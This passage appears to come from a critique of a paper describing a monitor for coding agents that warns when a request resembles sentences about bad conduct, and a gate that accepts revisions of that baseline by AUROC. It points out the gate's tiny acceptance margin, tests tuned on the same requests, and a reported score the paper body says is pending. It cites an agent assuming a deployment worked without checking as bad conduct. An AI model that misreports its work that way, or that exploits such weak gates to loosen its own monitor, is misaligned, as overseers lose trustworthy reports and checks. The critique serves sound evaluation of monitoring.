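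A gate can protect the baseline as well as the agent. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a detector for coding agents whose baseline is a collection of short sentences about good and bad conduct. One bad example is assuming that a deployment worked without checking the live site. The detector compares each user request with these sentences and warns the agent if the request is closer to the bad ones. Users can mark a warning as right or wrong, and the software then proposes a revised collection.

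The gate tests the proposed revision on 50 good and 50 bad requests and calculates the AUROC, here the chance that a good request scores better than a bad one. It accepts the revision if the AUROC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if the AUROC falls by more than 0.01, and marks anything in between as marginal. A tamper-evident log records the updates.

A revision needs only a very small improvement to be accepted. With 50 good and 50 bad requests there are 2,500 pairs to compare, so a single bad request that drops below 13 more of the good ones is enough. The requests are also a weak test, because the detector scored 0.92 on them only after Wang had added sentences based on its earlier mistakes on the same requests. In the summary, Wang reports a score of 0.83 on separate requests from real sessions, but writes in the body of the paper that those results are still to come. Wang has tried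 the revision process only on artificial warnings, so the results don't show how often the gate would stop a bad update in real use.
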